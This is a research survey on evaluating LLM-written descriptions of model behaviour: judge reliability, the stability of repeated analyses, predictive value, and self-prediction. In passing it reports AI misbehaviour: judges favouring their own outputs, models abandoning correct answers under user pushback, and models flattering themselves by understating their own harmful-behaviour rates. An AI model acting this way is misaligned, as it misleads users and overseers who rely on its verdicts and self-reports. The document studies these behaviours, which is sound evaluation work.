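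A judge model's favoritism toward its own outputs doesn't average out over many examples. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether responses met criteria that a program can check, such as containing no commas. The judges were right 81% to 91% of the time. On coding problems, GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time, but when code failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. In tests on open-weight models, the bias was stronger when a judge compared two responses directly, which is how difference statements are usually tested. A panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The safest choice is a judge unrelated to either subject model.

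Vague statements are the hardest to judge. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two judges scored the same 26 answers on several criteria. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 on whether an answer combined at least two papers, but almost no correlation on the most general criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), LLM judges' agreement with people on task quality was 88% of people's agreement with each other. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66%.

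Newer models have not solved this problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, decide whether medical responses met given criteria. The judges' agreement with each other was 0.38 on a scale like kappa's. Their majority verdicts scored 0.68 out of 1 when compared with physicians' verdicts, though physicians often disagree about such cases themselves.

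Han and Kim also had a model rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 but did not raise their agreement with human experts. The clearer wording apparently led the judges to agree on an interpretation that differed from the experts'. High agreement between judges, which VibeCheck measures with kappa, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

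Negative wording also causes judges to make errors. One of the medical criteria required that a response *not* ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked such questions, then marked the criterion as met. To test the statement "model A avoids follow-up questions", it is safer to ask the judge which response asks more follow-up questions and reverse the result.

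### Checking the judge

The best control is to count traits such as length, tables and emojis with a program instead of using judges, because judges can share a bias that adding more of them doesn't correct. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge's statement that model A is "more verbose" may therefore mean only that it writes more, while people also consider whether the words are needed.

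For other traits, a person has to check some of the judge's verdicts. Even a small sample gives a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. If 45 of 50 verdicts are right, the true accuracy is probably between 78% and 97%.

A hand-labeled sample can also correct a measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses the judge's detection rate, which is the share of responses with the trait that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of responses without the trait that it flags.

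true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge flags 20% of responses, detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%.

False alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviors. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the judge detects 90% of them but also flags 3% of harmless responses. It will flag 3.9% of all responses, and about three-quarters of those will be harmless. Most of the 3.4% frequency reported for Qwen's harmful advice could therefore be false alarms. But random false alarms would fall on both models about equally, and the judge named the fine-tuned one in all 17 verdicts. Those verdicts could still be wrong if the judge tends to rate short, blunt answers as more harmful. Reading the 17 pairs of responses would settle the question in less than an hour.

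The judge's error rates can also differ between the two subject models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends measuring them separately for each model, because even a small remaining bias can create a false difference when two models are nearly tied. Suppose both models show a trait in 12.5% of responses, and the judge detects 90% of cases in each. If its false-alarm rate is 10% for model A and 6% for model B, the measured rates will be 20% and 16.5%, and using more held-out pairs would only make this false difference look more certain.

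### Differences nobody proposed

Frequency and accuracy measure only the statements on the list, so a list of three obvious differences can score perfectly while leaving out ten others. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their comparison includes examples. The feature-based method missed how short the fine-tuned Qwen's responses were. The describer's statements only indirectly indicated that the newer Gemini used more mathematical notation, although the share of responses with formatted equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%.

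Researchers can estimate how much a method misses by testing it on differences they introduced themselves. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* compares a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one passing statement described the persona, even though only statements from groups of questions about other traits counted. On average, 65% of those groups produced a matching statement. However, a persona affects almost everything a model writes, so the method probably misses narrower changes more often.

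The wrong prompts can also hide a difference, as they did with the assumption about gender. No statement about the model trained to forget Harry Potter passed the check when the prompts were questions about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts were sentences from Wikipedia for the model to complete. According to these statements, the model more often left blanks, got people's roles wrong or gave vague answers.

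## Measuring whether a repeated analysis gives the same description

Developers can test the statements on a list against held-out outputs, but a second analysis of the original outputs might produce a different list. If the first analysis lists heavy use of tables as the main change in a new model and the second lists a friendlier tone, a developer who sees only one of them may act on a finding that came up by chance.

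Two analyses can differ for four reasons:

- **Repetition:** the describer picks each token partly at random, so identical input can produce different text.
- **Prompt:** someone words the instructions differently or asks for a different number of categories.
- **Describer:** another language model does the reading.
- **Sample or order:** the describer reads other outputs, or the same outputs in another order.

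How to correct a description depends on what caused the error. For example, repeating the analysis averages out randomness, but if a describer always misses sarcasm, finding the omission requires a different describer or a person.

### Matching statements by meaning

Describers rarely word a description the same way twice, so comparing two lists word for word would make almost any analysis look unstable. Suppose two runs of the same analysis list the following habits of a model, along with the number of responses that show each habit.

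| Run 1 | Responses | Run 2 | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tables | 120 | Puts data in rows and columns | 90 |
| Offers further help | 200 | Ends by offering to do more | 200 |
| Writes longer answers | 300 | Goes into more detail | 260 |
| Apologizes often | 40 | Uses emojis | 60 |
| Cites sources | 30 | Avoids medical advice | 20 |

No two entries have the same wording, but the first two rows clearly match in meaning. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi define two measures for such lists in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026). The first is *theme churn*:

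theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and M is the number of matches. With two matches between two lists of five themes, churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Churn is 0 when every theme has a match and 1 when none does.

The second measure, *volume disagreement*, applies only to matched themes. It is the difference between the two counts divided by the larger count, averaged over all matches. This ratio is 30/120, or 0.25, for tables and 0 for further help, where the counts are equal, so volume disagreement is 0.125.

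The third row shows how much the matching rule affects churn. If "writes longer answers" and "goes into more detail" count as the same theme, churn falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Bagal and colleagues decide whether themes match by comparing embeddings of their names, and require a similarity of at least 0.82 out of 1. Each theme can have only one partner, which prevents a vague theme from matching several specific ones. However, if one run splits a theme in two, the unmatched half counts as churn.

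Embeddings can also produce false matches. "Gives shorter answers" and "gives longer answers" are opposites, but their embeddings may be similar because both describe answer length. Anyone who uses this method for difference statements should therefore check separately that matched statements name the same model.

### Ten analyses of the same customer feedback

Bagal and colleagues had eight language models summarize the same 100 records of customer-support feedback. They asked for the top five reasons customers give feedback, the top three pain points and the top feature requests. They requested ten runs per question from each model, keeping the question and settings the same.

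Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, two lists of five themes would share about two themes for Claude and fewer than one for Gemini. A second set of runs with Claude Fable 5 gave 0.55, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that they differ.

Larger collections may make the lists less stable, but the evidence is weak. Claude Fable 5's churn rose from 0.55 with 100 records to 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.73 with 5,000. At the largest size, only three runs per question produced valid answers, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.20 to 1.

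The researchers then compared three methods on the same 1,000 records, all with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, Claude read all the records in one call. In the second, Claude read 100 records in each of ten calls and combined the findings in an eleventh. In the third, an agent looked up the answer in a stored taxonomy, where every record already had a theme.

| Method | Theme churn | Volume disagreement |
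|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.765 | 0.244 |
| Batches | 0.841 | 0.247 |
| Stored taxonomy | 0.104 | 0.000 |

Splitting the work into batches did not help overall. Compared with a single call, it lowered churn somewhat for the reasons behind the feedback (from 0.76 to 0.69) but raised it for pain points (from 0.72 to 0.90) and feature requests (from 0.82 to 0.93).

Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tried three prompts with the first two methods. The prompt with the lowest churn told Claude to use standard labels, avoid overlapping themes and break ties by a fixed rule, but its churn still averaged 0.80 across the two methods. The experiment measured only how much lists vary under the same prompt, so it doesn't show how much they differ between prompts.

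The stored taxonomy was much more stable, partly because the agent copied theme names from it almost word for word. When a model invents names each time, churn depends more on the matching rule. For Claude Fable 5 with 100 records, churn for the same lists was 0.36 with a loose similarity threshold of 0.76 and 0.81 with a strict one of 0.90, so a churn figure means little without its threshold. The stored taxonomy was more stable at every threshold the researchers tried.

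The perfect score on volume is unsurprising, because the agent was reading counts from already labeled records. The remaining instability arises when someone builds the taxonomy. A company that rebuilt it every month could see its themes change as much as if it had used no taxonomy, but Bagal and colleagues did not test this. Their data are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. The data also come from one company's customers, so the figures may be different for descriptions of model behavior.

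### Why themes recur in lists that don't match

Other results look more consistent. Chen and colleagues ran their method for describing reasoning five times on the same pair of models and the same coding questions, with a new random seed each time. The five runs produced 93 features, which software grouped by meaning into 17 clusters. Eleven clusters contained features from at least four runs, and only one was limited to a single run.

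If each cluster counts as one theme, these figures imply a churn between 0.12 and 0.34, depending on how many of the 11 clusters appeared in all five runs. That is far below the 0.62 to 0.88 for customer feedback, but the two studies measured different things. Clusters contained more than five features on average, so two fairly different features can count as the same theme.

The reasoning method also keeps adding features until its list stops changing. After the first few updates, many features had appeared in only one or two runs, but they appeared in the other runs later. Asking for only the top three or five themes cuts the list off early, so small changes in ranking can replace an entry.

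Suppose, for example, that a collection contains ten equally important themes, and each run names five of them at random. Two runs will share 2.5 themes on average, for a churn of 0.5, which means half the list is replaced. But each theme has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five runs, so someone who pools the runs will see the same ten themes recurring.

Broad categories also recur more easily than specific ones. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* manually compares its taxonomy with two others, made with either more errors and varied prompts or fewer errors and a smaller model. The common error patterns were similar in all three. But almost any list of model errors will include something like "logical reasoning error", so this is weak evidence that narrower categories would recur too. Each comparison also changed two things at once, so their effects can't be separated.

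### The same texts in another order

A describer's findings can depend on the order of the texts even when its randomness setting is zero. Jiang and colleagues planted unusual combinations in a collection of 1,000 texts, such as baseball rules explained in slang. They asked a language model to list up to ten pairs of unrelated features that tended to occur together. Over ten reshuffles, the model found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others. The order doesn't affect their feature-based method, because it counts features in each text separately.

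In a second test, the model read ten different batches of 1,000 texts. When 1% of the texts were planted, it found the baseball combination in all ten batches but the Croatian texts full of emojis in only one. When 0.5% were planted, it found the baseball combination in four batches and the Croatian texts in two.

A finding that appears in only one run may still be true. If a describer detects a real pattern in a fifth of its runs, it needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. Rare behaviors are especially likely to be detected in only a few runs, and they may be the ones a developer most needs to know about.

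### Changing the limit on categories

In *From Images to Tasks* (2026), Ye, Counts and colleagues give enough detail to compare the effect of repeating an analysis with the effect of changing its prompt. They used TnT-LLM to sort conversations in which people had uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot. They built the taxonomy three times with a limit of 10 categories and three times with a limit of 20. Two researchers then decided which category names meant the same thing, such as "Code Generation" and "Programming Assistance".

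Their lists and their table of equivalent names make it possible to calculate theme churn between the runs.

| Limit | Churn by exact name | Churn by meaning | By meaning, without the starting categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 20 categories | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

Most of the apparent instability came from differences in wording. But every run started from the same six categories, including "Recognition" and "Reasoning", which the researchers took from earlier benchmarks. These nearly always survived, so including them makes the method look more stable. The categories that the describer added itself changed much more between runs, though these figures are rough because each run added only two to four.

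Raising the limit changed the list no more than repeating the analysis did. No run produced more than ten categories, and average churn was 0.13 both between runs with different limits and between runs with the same limit.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that all their runs converged on the same ten categories is true only of the pooled results. Just one of the six Copilot runs contained all ten, and none of three further runs on ChatGPT conversations had a category for code or for document processing.

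### Another model as describer

Researchers have studied the choice of describer least. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 throughout and call the effect of this choice underexplored. Bagal and colleagues tested eight models but compared each one only with itself, so their results don't show whether Claude and GPT would list the same themes. Sun and colleagues found that their four describers agreed about formatting but not tone, which suggests that descriptions of concrete traits depend less on the describer.

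*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In the study, five models built taxonomies of software problems from eight collections that experts had already sorted. Each model used both TnT-LLM and CLIMB, which clusters the texts before a language model names the groups.

Counting approximate matches, the models' taxonomies covered on average between 87% and 90% of the experts' categories with TnT-LLM, and between 77% and 85% with CLIMB. Nakashima and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of model matters little.

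But these figures compare each model's taxonomy with the experts', not with the other models'. Two models that each cover 88% of the experts' categories must share at least 76% of them, but any categories they add could be completely different. The models did differ in how many they added. Although the researchers specified the size, TnT-LLM taxonomies by GPT-5.2 had on average 1.9 times as many categories as the experts', while those by Gemini 3 Pro had about the same number.

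The researchers also repeated the process five times on their smallest collection. With TnT-LLM, the highest and lowest coverage differed by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 16 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If two describers are each run only once, their coverage could therefore differ by this much through randomness alone. CLIMB's taxonomies varied less in structure, partly because the user fixes the number of clusters in advance.

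### A procedure for repeated analysis

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to know how far to trust a description:

1. Save the outputs and run exactly the same analysis at least five times, or ten if an important decision depends on it. A theme that the describer names in a fifth of its runs has a 33% chance of being absent from all of five runs, and an 11% chance of being absent from all of ten.
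2. Change one thing at a time, such as the order of the outputs, the wording of the prompt, the sample or the describer, and repeat each new version several times. Compare churn between the old and new versions with churn within each version. Only the excess is due to the change.
3. Match statements by meaning, check some of the matches by hand, and calculate churn with both a strict and a loose threshold.
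4. Pool the statements from all runs, merge those with the same meaning, and record how many runs produced each one. Keep the statements that appeared only once.
5. Fix the wording of the merged list and test every statement on held-out outputs. Use this test to measure how common each behavior is, because the describer's own counts can change from run to run.

The report should include the model versions, the prompt, the matching rule and the number of runs, including any that failed. In the customer-feedback study, Qwen 3.7 Plus gave a valid answer in only 14 of 30 attempts. The report should also treat the run, not the pair, as the unit of evidence, because ten runs form 45 pairs and one odd run affects nine of them. Bagal and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by leaving out one run at a time.

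The fifth step is needed because a stable description can still be wrong. For example, if a stored taxonomy puts late refunds under "payment errors", every run will give the same misleading count. In an invented example, a developer has pooled ten runs and tested three of the resulting statements on 500 held-out pairs.

| Statement about model A | Runs that produced it | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
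| Uses more tables | 10 of 10 | 11% | 96% |
| Has a warmer tone | 8 of 10 | 60% | 52% |
| Gives harmful advice more often | 1 of 10 | 3% | 100% |

The statement about tone is stable, but the judge picks the expected model barely more often than chance. The statement about harmful advice appeared only once, but it was right in all 15 pairs to which it applied. A rule that kept only statements found in most runs would discard the statement about harmful advice and keep the one about tone.

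## Testing whether a description predicts what a model will do

A description may not help anyone predict how a model will respond to a new prompt, even if it passes a test on held-out outputs and recurs in every run. In Yang and colleagues' contrastive test, the guesser matches report cards to answers that already exist. A judge that measures a statement's frequency and accuracy also sees both responses beforehand, and VibeCheck predicts how users will vote on finished answers. Someone about to use a model has only the prompt. For example, knowing that Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with "Of course!" helps people recognize its answers, but it doesn't help them decide whether to trust the model with a tax question.

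In a hypothetical example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model's explanation of its own behavior is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can use it to predict every refusal. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) says the practical aim is for people to use a system's output where it is likely to be right and override it where it is likely to fail.

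### Measuring the gain

The *predictive value* of a description is how much better someone predicts the model's behavior with it than without it. Suppose a model's report card lists combinatorics as a weakness. On 100 new questions, the model gets 12 of the 20 combinatorics questions wrong and 8 of the other 80. A reader who knows only that the model is usually right would predict a right answer every time and be correct 80 times. A reader with the card would predict wrong answers on the combinatorics questions and right answers on the rest, and be correct 12 + 72 = 84 times. The card's predictive value is therefore 4 percentage points. Comparing the 84% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would overstate it.

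Four points are worth more when only 20 were available. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, this is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The result depends on what the reader without the description has instead.

| What the other reader has | What a gain over this reader rules out |
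|---|---|
| Only the prompt | The prompt alone gave the answer away |
| A generic description of AI assistants | The description would fit any assistant |
| The model's overall score | The description only conveys how good the model is |
| A few of the model's responses | Raw examples would have worked as well |

A true description of a model can do little to help predict its individual responses. The newer Gemini revision that Kempf and colleagues studied used tables in 13.9% of its responses, so someone who always predicts "no table" is right 86% of the time. Learning that the revision "uses more tables" gives them no reason to change their prediction for any particular prompt, but learning when it uses tables could.

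### Copying the other model's output

The cleanest test of predictive value concerns small classifiers, not language models. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), in *VERBA*, trained pairs of simple programs, such as logistic regressions and decision trees, to predict things like whether someone will donate blood. The accuracy of the two classifiers in a pair differed by at most five points, but they gave different outputs in 15 to 30% of cases. The test works as follows:

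1. A describer reads a sample of cases with both classifiers' outputs and writes down how the two differ.
2. An evaluator, Llama 3.3 70B, receives the description, new cases and one classifier's outputs. It infers the other classifier's outputs.
3. The researchers swap the two classifiers, repeat the second step and average the results.

When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the descriptions, the evaluator was right on 64% of the cases where pairs of logistic regressions disagreed about blood donors and on 83% of the cases where they agreed. The pairs disagreed on 20 to 25% of cases. At the midpoint of 22.5%, overall accuracy would be 0.225 × 64% + 0.775 × 83%, or 78.7%. An evaluator that ignored the description and copied the known output would be right whenever the classifiers agreed, or 77.5% of the time.

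Doda and colleagues compare their scores with random guessing, so the copying scores in the table are calculated from the rates of disagreement. The other figures are the paper's own averages over several pairs.

| Classifiers | Describer | Right on disagreements | Right on agreements | Right overall | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, blood donors, 20–25% disagreement | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 83% | 80% | 75–80% |
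| Logistic regression, blood donors, 25–30% disagreement | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 85% | 81% | 70–75% |
| Logistic regression, car ratings, 20–25% disagreement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 84% | 75% | 75–80% |
| Decision trees, blood donors, 20–25% disagreement | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 86% | 83% | 75–80% |
| The same, with the trees' rules shown to the describer | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 94% | 90% | 75–80% |

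The first two rows have almost the same overall accuracy, but the evaluator improved on copying by much more in the second. In the third, it did no better than copying. The clearest success is in the last row, where the describer could read both the decision rules and the outputs.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well the evaluator located disagreements in the first row. A blood donor case has only two possible outputs, so the evaluator must change the known output to be right about a disagreement. Out of 1,000 cases, it would correctly change 144 of the 225 disagreements and wrongly change 132 of the 775 agreements. It was much better than chance at locating disagreements, but its mistakes on the agreements nearly canceled the benefit. To credit the description with this ability, researchers would also need to test an evaluator that sees the same cases and outputs but not the description.

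### Evaluators that answer the question themselves

A language model asked to predict another model's answers may solve the problems itself and give its own answers as predictions. If it solves them all correctly and the other model is right 90% of the time, its predictions will be 90% accurate whatever the description contains.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this shortcut with text classifiers, such as those that sort biographies by occupation. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. An evaluator that always gave the correct answer would therefore predict the classifier's output 50% of the time. On several datasets, an evaluator that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so it must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

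Adding explanations helped only slightly. For a classifier that separates dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used words such as "professor" and "scholarship". Evaluators scored 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, probably because evaluators could not rely on their own answers.

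Hiding the category names creates a different shortcut. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels like "Class_1", the best explanation simply revealed which name belonged to which label and said nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such an uninformative explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes. The second recommendation also applies to report cards, because only examples the model gets wrong can show that a list of its weaknesses is useful.

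### What models predict about themselves

Developers can also ask a model how it would behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-descriptions with measured behavior in nine evaluations, covering subjects such as lying under pressure, discrimination and cheating on tasks. It tested 12 models, counting three of them twice, once with reasoning and once without.

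Each evaluation measures the rate of a behavior under many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its self-description could not be used to find the subjects where it abandons correct answers most often.

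| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI assistants in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
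| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves predicted their behavior no better than asking them about AI in general, and their answers about themselves matched other models' behavior almost as well as their own. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models estimating their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 points lower than those of a generic AI agent. The largest models showed no clear advantage in describing themselves.

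A model that describes another model has learned what AI assistants are usually like, so it can write a plausible description that would fit most of them. For example, "becomes less reliable on unfamiliar subjects" may predict a model's mistakes well even though it is true of most models. Detecting this requires comparing the description with a generic one, or checking it against other models' behavior.

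The study doesn't show that outside descriptions are generic, because a describer reads the subject model's outputs and a model describing itself usually doesn't. The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, even made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. But it read measured rates and made its own predictions, while a describer reads text and writes a description for someone else. It also scored well below a prediction based on the other models' average, though that average had the advantage of being measured under the tested conditions.

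The correlations measure whether someone can tell where a model will misbehave more, while a difference statement is about whether model A misbehaves more than model B. An average over other models cannot show how one model departs from them, which matters most where models differ. In one of two tests of agents following policies, the average had a correlation of −0.09 with a model's behavior, and the outside model did no better, at −0.12.

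### Predicting answers to altered questions

Models do better when they explain a single decision and are tested on similar cases. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a case that differed from the original in at most two features. All the predictors saw the original answer, so the baseline already reflected any accuracy gained by copying it.

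Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. The models' randomness limits how large the gain can be. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would give a normalized gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with its explanations.

Replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer preserved about 88 to 95% of the normalized gain, depending on the model family. A plausible reason for the answer was useful even when it came from another model explaining its own decision. Self-explanations still had an advantage of about 2 to 4 points, which suggests that they contain some information specific to the model.

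Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 5 to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. But when the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve into the men.

People may benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to one about a sports car. The volunteers first saw only the original question and answer, then saw them with GPT-4's explanation.

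The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after the explanation, a difference of about 15 answers in 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people surer but hardly more accurate could lead them to check a model less often. Volunteers did worst when the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, answering 36% correctly before the explanation and 40% after it. In several of the difficult cases, the explanation didn't address what had changed.

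The gains were much larger for language models, about 15 points for the stronger one and 31 for the weaker, but these figures are hard to compare with the human ones. The weaker model scored only 40.5% on one group of yes-or-no questions before it saw the explanations, probably because it could decline to guess, so some of its gain may come from guessing more often. The language models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human readers.

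In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini did not reliably predict answers better after a language model rewrote the explanations to be more fluent. The information in the explanations mattered more than their fluency.

### Choosing a model for each prompt

A *router* is a program that sends each prompt to one of several models. If written descriptions predict which model will do well on a prompt, a router that uses them should beat one that always picks the best model overall.

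*RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and 600 prompts. Its profiles came from public information, such as model cards and benchmark scores, rather than from the models' outputs.

| How the router chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.508 |
| Plain text profiles | 0.532 |
| Always the best single model | 0.547 |
| Text profiles enriched with information about related models and benchmarks | 0.580 |
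| The best model for each prompt, known in advance | 0.679 |

The router chose the model whose profile was most similar to the prompt. With plain profiles, it did worse than always using the strongest model. It did better with enriched profiles, though each result comes from a single run. Similarity is a crude way to use a description, because a profile that mentions a weakness in math may resemble a math prompt as closely as one that mentions a strength.

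Xu and colleagues also added a new model to routers that they had trained on seven others. With text profiles, the routers sent a prompt to the new model and got a correct answer in at most 0.7% of cases. Numerical profiles raised this to 41%.

Other routers have worked better with descriptions of unfamiliar models. *Router-R1* (2025) improved when its developers added two models for which it had only text descriptions. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) replaced the three models a router chose most often with ones it had never used. The router's average score fell from 59.3% to 54.0%, and it chose the new models for 98% of prompts. But the replacements included strong, well-known models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the router may not have needed detailed descriptions to pick them.

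*TSRouter* (2026), which handles questions about data over time, provides the missing comparison by testing the same router without the descriptions. Removing them lowered its score only from 51.2 to 50.5, and the score rose slightly on forecasting questions. The router still had the models' names and the results of earlier prompts, which evidently gave it most of the information it needed.

Numbers attached to named skills have been better at predicting what a model will do. *SkillEval* reports that its profiles predicted models' results on new questions more accurately than average scores did. The predictions come from the numbers, while the skill names make the profiles readable. The paper also reports that using the profiles to route questions to models cut costs by more than 60% and improved performance.

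### New kinds of prompt and new versions

None of these studies measures how much better people predict a chat model's responses to new prompts after reading a description written from its outputs. Balakrishnan and colleagues came close by having a language model estimate scores from a written report, but the report summarized the same prompts the scores were based on.

There is better evidence on whether named weaknesses persist on new questions. *TIDE* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to propose ways to divide benchmark questions into groups, then kept the divisions that best separated a model's successes from its failures or one model from another. It built the groups from 1,500 questions per benchmark and tested them on 1,500 more. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 33 points lower in its weak groups than overall, so a warning about those groups would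 have been valuable. On MMLU-Pro, the difference for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.6 points, too small to matter to most users.

The ranking of weaknesses from worst to mildest was also fairly stable between the two halves, with correlations of 0.70 to 1, compared with −0.87 to 1 for EvalTree. Many of these correlations are exactly 0.80 or 1, as often happens with very short lists, so small differences between methods mean little.

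Predicting answers to new questions from the same benchmark is a mild test of a description. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test, predicting a model's decisions from its probability estimates and its estimates from its decisions. More capable models were more consistent across the two, so predicting their responses required less information about each setting. The predictions relied on beliefs inferred from the responses rather than on a written description, but the result suggests that descriptions may predict behavior on unfamiliar tasks better when the model is more capable.

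A description of a model can become wrong when a new version is released, even if the model's overall score barely changes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues found that the newer model scored 41.2 points lower on calculations with large numbers. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because it was the largest among many groups of questions, and the group may have been small, since a difference of seven questions out of 17 would also be 41.2 points.

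Further training can have the same effect. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behavior, and the models became better at describing it. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their new descriptions partly described the models as they were before the training.
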